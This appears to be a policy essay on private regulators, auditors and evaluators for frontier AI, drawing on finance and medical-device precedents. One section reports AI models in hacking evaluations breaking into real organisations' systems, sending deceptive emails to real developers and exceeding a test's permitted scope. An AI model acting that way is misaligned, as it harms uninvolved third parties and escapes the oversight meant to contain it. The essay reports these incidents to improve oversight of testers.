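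This is a weak argument against public regulation of frontier AI. The basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it, but harm to other people is the main reason for regulating frontier developers. When the researchers added large harms to other people, slowing companies too much became a much smaller concern.

The case for vigilant incentives depends on the government discovering what private regulators miss. If it never did, it couldn't take the money back, and a low-quality regulator would earn 1.2 units however its clients behaved, compared with 0.2 for a high-quality one. Real companies might also misjudge their regulator's quality. The model has many more companies than the frontier AI industry, so a real market might not settle into the same pattern.

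### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also persuade companies to join a regulatory market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes doing this by protecting them from some lawsuits. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. The bill lost its own liability shield before it became law.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits by injured people) over harm that users caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People could still sue if the developer's model escaped from a test and harmed someone, and civil rights and consumer protection laws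 would still apply.

Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern technology with many uses. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company just because the criminal used a phone. Juries with no special knowledge of AI could set safety standards, and victims might sue the richest company involved instead of the most responsible one. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under a separate American scheme for vaccine injuries.

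But the shield would remove a deterrent before anyone knew whether the private regulator was an adequate replacement. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would save a developer $15 million in expected lawsuit costs. The shield would remove that financial reason to install the safeguard, so installation would depend on whether the private regulator required it.

Ball suggests that the commission could revoke the licences of lenient regulators, which would remove all their clients' protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then have reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Nuclear operators watched each other for a similar reason after Three Mile Island. But if one private regulator certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all those developers to lawsuits because of one client's failure.

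Anton Leicht raises a different problem in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He argues that companies will join only if they fear lawsuits, so lawmakers who want the scheme to succeed have a reason not to make liability law fairer or more predictable. He also doubts that lawsuits deter developers who expect their next model to change the world. If he is right, the liability shield would weaken deterrence less than it seems to, but it would also attract fewer companies. The government would still need the power to stop a dangerous release in advance.

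Ball suggests weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care, as in the May 2025 version of SB 813. Starting with a presumption would be safer, because lawmakers could strengthen the protection once a private regulator had a good record. Ball warns that some companies might not join for such limited protection, but that is better than giving them full protection in return for untested supervision.

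### One regulator for the whole industry

Some American officials and companies want a single private regulator for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to review models at the industry's expense, but Claims Journal (2026) reported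 that it was unclear what tests the administration would require or how it would fund them.

A single compulsory regulator would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. But it would have no competitors to expose its mistakes, and the companies it regulated would help to run it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes several protections against capture by the industry. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator, so no developer could threaten to withhold funding. If the regulator failed to write a rule that its government supervisor had asked for, the supervisor could write its own.

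Thomas would build the supervisor around the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation because the SEC lacks the expertise to test models for biological or cyber threats. That seems sensible because a supervisor that cannot understand the tests would have to trust the body it supervises.

### Giving a private body the power to punish

An AI version of FINRA might be able to stop a company from releasing a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow private bodies to help with regulation only if public officials keep ultimate authority.

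FINRA has run into this limit. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the lawsuit that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion can put a broker out of business. The private authority that regulates American horse racing has faced similar legal challenges.

Close supervision would reduce the legal risk but could make the private body as slow as the agencies it was supposed to improve on. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took over authority from the private bodies it supervised. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman hoped the government would keep its power in reserve. Congress expanded the SEC's powers over the private bodies in 1975, after those bodies failed to deal with some of the industry's problems.

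Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve every rule. A developer could appeal a penalty to the private body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas still expects this to work faster than ordinary regulation, because industry experts would draft the rules. Congress could in theory let a government agency hire AI engineers for $1 million a year and simplify its procedures, but Thomas points out that Congress does not usually do this.

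Thomas also wants to shield the board from political interference by barring the president from removing its members. This makes the constitutional problem harder, because the courts want elected officials to have more control over private regulators. Supervisor approval partly addresses the problem, but it also gives the president's appointees a way to influence the rules.

The Cato Institute would instead have several private bodies develop standards and test models, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. The federal cybersecurity agency could supervise one, for example, and the health department another. Only a government agency could impose a serious penalty or block a release without an independent public review first. Developers might look for the most lenient body, so the government would set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

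This division is better than giving one private body every job, because technical tests can change without a long approval process and a company facing a ban gets a public decision and a right of appeal. Congress would need to set short deadlines for urgent cases and decide whether a developer could release its model during an appeal.

The same objection applies to Hadfield and Clark's private regulators if they can fine companies. A company can choose its regulator, but it must sign a contract with one of them, so the regulation is not voluntary. Ball's proposal is probably easier to defend, since a developer that declines to join keeps its existing legal position.

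### Competition and leniency

Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators will not compete on quality, because all of them must achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licences. That is true only if the government notices when they fail. Otherwise, a regulator can win clients by checking less, as New York's garages seem to have done when testing car emissions.

The small number of frontier developers makes this problem worse. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its income. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for companies to switch. But easier switching also lets a developer more easily threaten to leave a strict regulator. The government could prevent the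 most obvious abuse by forbidding a company to switch while its regulator is investigating it.

A regulatory market would also save the government less work in frontier AI than in other fields. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But frontier AI has only six developers, so the government would have about as many regulators to supervise as companies. The scheme seems better suited to self-driving cars or hiring software, where there are more companies and failures are easier to count.

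A government that uses a regulatory market will need its own technical staff and a secure budget to pay them. Hadfield and Clark accept this, but The Dispatch warns that lawmakers may lose interest in keeping that expertise once private bodies do the daily work. The government would then find it harder to revoke a licence, because it would have to rely on the private regulator's account of what went wrong.

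These staff could also run back-checks, like those in Gujarat, on a random sample of the AI systems that each private regulator oversees. If they found 20 serious problems and the regulator had already caught 12 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, the same as the high-quality regulator's in the model by Bova and colleagues. The true rate could be lower, because the government's staff and the private regulator might have missed the same problems.

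## How intermediaries fail, and who oversees them

A government that licenses private regulators or relies on auditors, certifiers or evaluators has to notice when they fail. Some fail because they lack skill or time. Others fail through capture, which means that another party in the regulatory system dominates them and they no longer do their job independently.

### Four forms of capture

Capture usually means that a firm has come to dominate its regulator. The RIT model adds an intermediary to the regulator and the target, so it allows for three more forms of capture. The AI examples in this table are all hypothetical.

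| Who dominates whom | How it happens | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm over regulator** | The regulator needs the firm's information, or its staff hope to work there | An AI agency lets a developer write its own safety tests because nobody else understands the model |
| **Firm over intermediary** | The firm chooses, pays or admits the intermediary | An evaluator softens a finding so that the developer will let it back next year |
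| **Intermediary over regulator** | The regulator needs the intermediary's expertise to write rules | Audit firms persuade a government to require cheap document reviews instead of tests on models |
| **Regulator over intermediary** | The regulator can fund, license or dismiss the intermediary | A government that wants its national AI company to launch first threatens the licence of an auditor with doubts |

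An intermediary can protect a regulator from capture, as public-interest groups are meant to do in tripartism. But a firm can also influence the regulator through the intermediary, for example by getting a friendly auditor to recommend weaker rules. Competition between intermediaries makes this easier if the firm chooses among them, since it needs only one that is willing to cooperate.

No developer is known to have dictated an evaluator's conclusions, but a developer can also weaken evaluators by making its employees afraid to talk to them. Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and worried that someone would search their phones, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. If he is right about the fear, even independent evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff.

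Intermediaries can influence a regulator without meaning any harm. Inspection companies tend to prefer checking documents to visiting sites, because it costs less and gives more consistent results, and they encourage regulators to write rules that can be checked this way. Lawmakers who know little about AI also depend on evaluators for basic facts. In September 2026, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about incidents involving AI agents (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That is ordinary expert advice, but a legislature with no experts of its own would struggle to tell when such advice also served the adviser.

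A regulator's control over an intermediary can be useful if it stops the intermediary from gradually siding with the firms it checks, but it does harm when the regulator uses the intermediary to look busy or to hide its own mistakes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. A government could have good reason to investigate such ties, but it could also use them as an excuse to drop an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

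### Ratings written into bank rules

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators used these grades to decide how much capital (money from its owners that could absorb losses) a bank needed.

The grades mattered a lot for mortgage-backed securities, which banks made by pooling thousands of home loans and selling rights to the repayments. Under American rules from 2001, a bank holding $100 million of these securities generally needed $1.6 million of capital if an agency rated them AAA, $8 million if it rated them BBB and $16 million if it rated them BB. The bank would have needed about $4 million for ordinary home loans worth the same amount. A private company's opinion could therefore let a bank hold much less capital for a security than for the loans inside it.

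The credit rating agencies generally did not check the loan data that banks gave them, and no rule required them to. Their models also gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. The bank that put a security together paid for the rating and could take its business to another agency. In 2008, SEC staff published some of the agencies' internal messages. One analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it", even though she thought her firm's model missed half the risk.

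The problem came to light when borrowers stopped paying. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading hundreds of securities at a time, and each downgrade raised the capital needed by banks that held the security, just as they were losing money. An official inquiry reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

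Governments then began to supervise the rating agencies much more closely and made them publish the main elements of their models. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to take ratings out of their rules. Standard & Poor's later paid about $1.4 billion, and Moody's about $864 million, to settle government claims over their ratings.

Banks and other issuers still pay for most ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. Congress replaced this plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. The reforms made American regulators less dependent on ratings but did much less to change the agencies' incentives.

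### Implants that nobody tested

European authorities let Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sell its breast implants because it had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body. TÜV reviewed the design documents, which described medical-grade silicone, and assessed the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times over about ten years and announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence that the company used industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived.

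TÜV never had the implants tested, and it never examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. Courts later disagreed about whether TÜV should have done more, but TÜV had little financial reason to, because PIP had chosen it and paid its fees.

French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from France's medicines agency went to the factory and found the unapproved silicone, and the agency took the implants off the market that month. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

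The EU responded by tightening both its inspection rules and its selection of certifiers. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Experts from the European Commission and other countries help to assess each certifier before its own government can designate it. Fewer certifiers qualified, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for medical devices, partly because the remaining certifiers could not handle the work. The EU's AI Act also relies on certifiers of this kind, known as notified bodies, so strict selection could cause similar delays there.

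Accreditation alone may not be enough. In August 2012 an accredited auditing firm certified a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, and weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people.

### What a regulator needs to know

Regulators made a similar mistake with ratings and implants when they treated an outsider's judgement as neutral and expert without finding out how the outsider reached it. In *The Role of Third Parties in Regulatory Systems*, Black (2024) returns to her advice that regulators should list the outsiders they depend on and ask whether each has the skill and resources for the job, what it wants, and how these things might change.

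It also needs to know the outsider's position in the market. Many banks may each sensibly decide to rent computers from the same cloud provider, but together they create a single point of failure that no bank can see from its own contract. Three companies dominate the cloud market, so the loss of one could disrupt much of the financial system.

An outsider can also weaken a regulator's policy. Regulators in England and Wales allowed solicitors to work in new kinds of business, but still required them to have professional insurance. Black cites anecdotal reports that insurers would not cover the new businesses, and that the reform therefore achieved less than the regulators intended.

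Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari (2026), in *If The Authorities Do Not Have Sufficient Resources*, studied how Finland chose the public authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and found that the authorities themselves were a source of uncertainty for companies. They recommend that before appointing an authority, governments check whether it has the RIT model's four capacities (operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy).

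Black suggests several remedies for an outsider that no one regulates. The regulator can control the outsider indirectly, by telling regulated firms what to put in their contracts with it. The regulator can also talk to the outsider informally and invite it to join emergency exercises. If the danger is still too great, the regulator can ask the legislature for direct power over the outsider, though it will then need more staff. Since 2025, for example, the EU's financial supervisors have been able to directly oversee critical technology suppliers, including cloud computing providers.

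When a third party already has its own regulator, the two regulators may want different things. For example, accounting standards now require banks to record expected losses early, which reduces their capital in a recession, when bank supervisors would rather they kept lending. The law may also prevent the two regulators from sharing what they know.

### A testing firm's mistake reaches four developers

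AI developers hire Irregular, a cybersecurity company, to test how well their models can hack. It builds imitation company networks for the models to attack. In 2026 some of these tests had an internet connection they should not have had, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic, one of Irregular's clients, found the problem. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, the earliest from April. In the most serious, a model got into a database of real customer or business records. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations four days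 later. The two it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Both companies contributed to the mistake. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment gave them access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding and accepts that either company could have prevented it by checking the connections first or watching the logs. It promised to make changes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

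Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes part of the problem to "human oversight" by the company's engineers, who had given an imaginary target the name of a real website. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time to check the set-up. It also found the incidents hard to spot, because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and hacking tests are full of suspicious activity anyway.

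The public learned about the incidents gradually. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published an account six days later. Meta confirmed its own case that week. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

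Irregular describes all this as one underlying issue. That is a reasonable description of the cause, and Constantin points out that a badly configured test is less alarming than four companies losing control of four models. But Irregular does not say in its account how many organisations the models attacked. The computer scientist Alan Woodward accused the company of "marketing spin", according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

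Nobody has publicly settled who should compensate the victims. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer questions from Martin about possible legal action or contact with the police. The victims had not agreed to take part in the tests, so they probably could not rely on a contract with the testing firm or the developers.

Public testers can make similar mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, but did not tell them clearly how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 cases of models going beyond the test, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers. The institute's own monitoring flagged the activity after three days, and staff contained it within about an hour. Irregular's problem lasted about three months before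 Anthropic found it.

Testing dangerous abilities before a release is still worthwhile, but both the tester and the developer need supervision. California's register of auditors will open too late to have helped, and may not cover tests like Irregular's. Regulating the contracts, as Black suggests, would be quicker. OpenAI has promised to review its terms for outside tests, including those on isolation, monitoring and when to stop. A regulator could make such terms compulsory for every developer. It could also require testers to report incidents to it directly, so the public would not have to wait for each client to announce them.

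### Checking the checkers

Accreditation is the most common way to supervise intermediaries. It can keep out auditors with no training or an obvious conflict of interest, but it mostly shows that an auditor can do good work. The regulator learns more about the work itself from back-checks like those in Gujarat.

Publishing each auditor's results can also help if a strict auditor is what the customers want, as it is for buyers who will suffer if a factory is unsafe. But a factory owner with something to hide can use the same results to find a lenient auditor.

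The regulator can also withdraw an auditor's status. This threat works best when other auditors can take over the work. After the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most big companies, so governments had good reason to avoid losing another. AI oversight has the same problem, since a ban on METR would deprive both Anthropic and OpenAI of an evaluator. A regulator could more easily fine an evaluator or ban it from particular kinds of test, and California will be able to suspend an IVO as well as remove it.

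Someone also has to check the organisation that checks the auditors, as the FDA does with the accreditation bodies in its food scheme. In principle, this chain of checks could go on forever. Many accreditation bodies also assess one another through international associations.

Adding another layer of oversight at the top achieves little if each layer only reads the files of the one below. Suppose auditors produce 1,000 reports a year and falsify 100 of them. An accreditor that checks 100 reports at random will pick about ten false ones. If it only reads the files behind those reports, it may recognise just two of the false ones, because the auditors have kept their paperwork tidy. A higher body that reviews the accreditor's files will probably find no more. If the accreditor instead repeats the measurements at those 100 sites, it might recognise nine. A regulator with money for another layer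 should usually spend it on repeating more of the auditors' original work.

The chain of oversight has to end somewhere, usually with an elected government. Voters can remove a government but rarely know much about auditing, so they depend on people outside the chain who can see the results, such as the surgeons who reported ruptured implants.

### Does inspecting auditors improve audits?

The best-studied body of this kind is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Before then, American accounting firms reviewed each other. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through fees, so it does not depend on contributions from the auditors.

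The PCAOB holds yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They can find out whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, but they do not repeat the whole audit. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

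Some good evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Several foreign governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The countries may have differed in other ways, but all three results suggest better audits.

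Inspections started at different times for different auditors, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, used these differences to study the effect of inspections. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is weaker evidence that the figures had become more accurate.

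Companies seem to make less use of inspection results. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that audit firms did not lose clients over poor inspection reports. The PCAOB also keeps its criticism of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This encourages firms to improve but hides useful information from their clients.

PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. In 39 per cent of those they examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. The PCAOB tends to choose risky audits, so these figures do not represent audits in general. They also can't show what auditors would have done without inspections.

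Inspectors also need oversight. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accountancy firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring former PCAOB staff. KPMG then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way if it learned which of its models an inspector would test.

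### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for frontier AI, an "auditor of auditors". It would inspect auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than a government department and so compete for AI experts.

The proposal mentions having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which is a stronger check than reading working papers. If six developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating two of them would add about a third to the total cost. Two auditors might disagree because the methods are new, not because one was careless, so the body should look for patterns before punishing anyone. Even an honest disagreement would help show which methods are unreliable.

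AI auditors could accredit specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity before any law requires it. Brundage and colleagues also want academics to train as auditors, which would increase the supply of auditors who do not work for AI companies. When the PCAOB began, it could build on existing accounting and auditing standards, but an AI body would have to accredit people while researchers were still working out what a good audit looks like, so it would need to revise its standards often and require specialists to renew their accreditation.

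The body would need protection from capture too. Under the proposal, it would have several sources of funding and clear rules on conflicts of interest, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled it. That would make its standards more credible abroad, but the governments might block each other's candidates or argue over which secrets its inspectors could see.

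Congress can also close or weaken such a body. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the measure out of the final law. An AI body that had just published an embarrassing inspection report could face the same threat. Funding it through a levy set in law would give it some protection.

Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least four times a year. The reports would cover, for example, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. AI companies should probably pay their share through a pooled fund, for the same reason that auditors need one.
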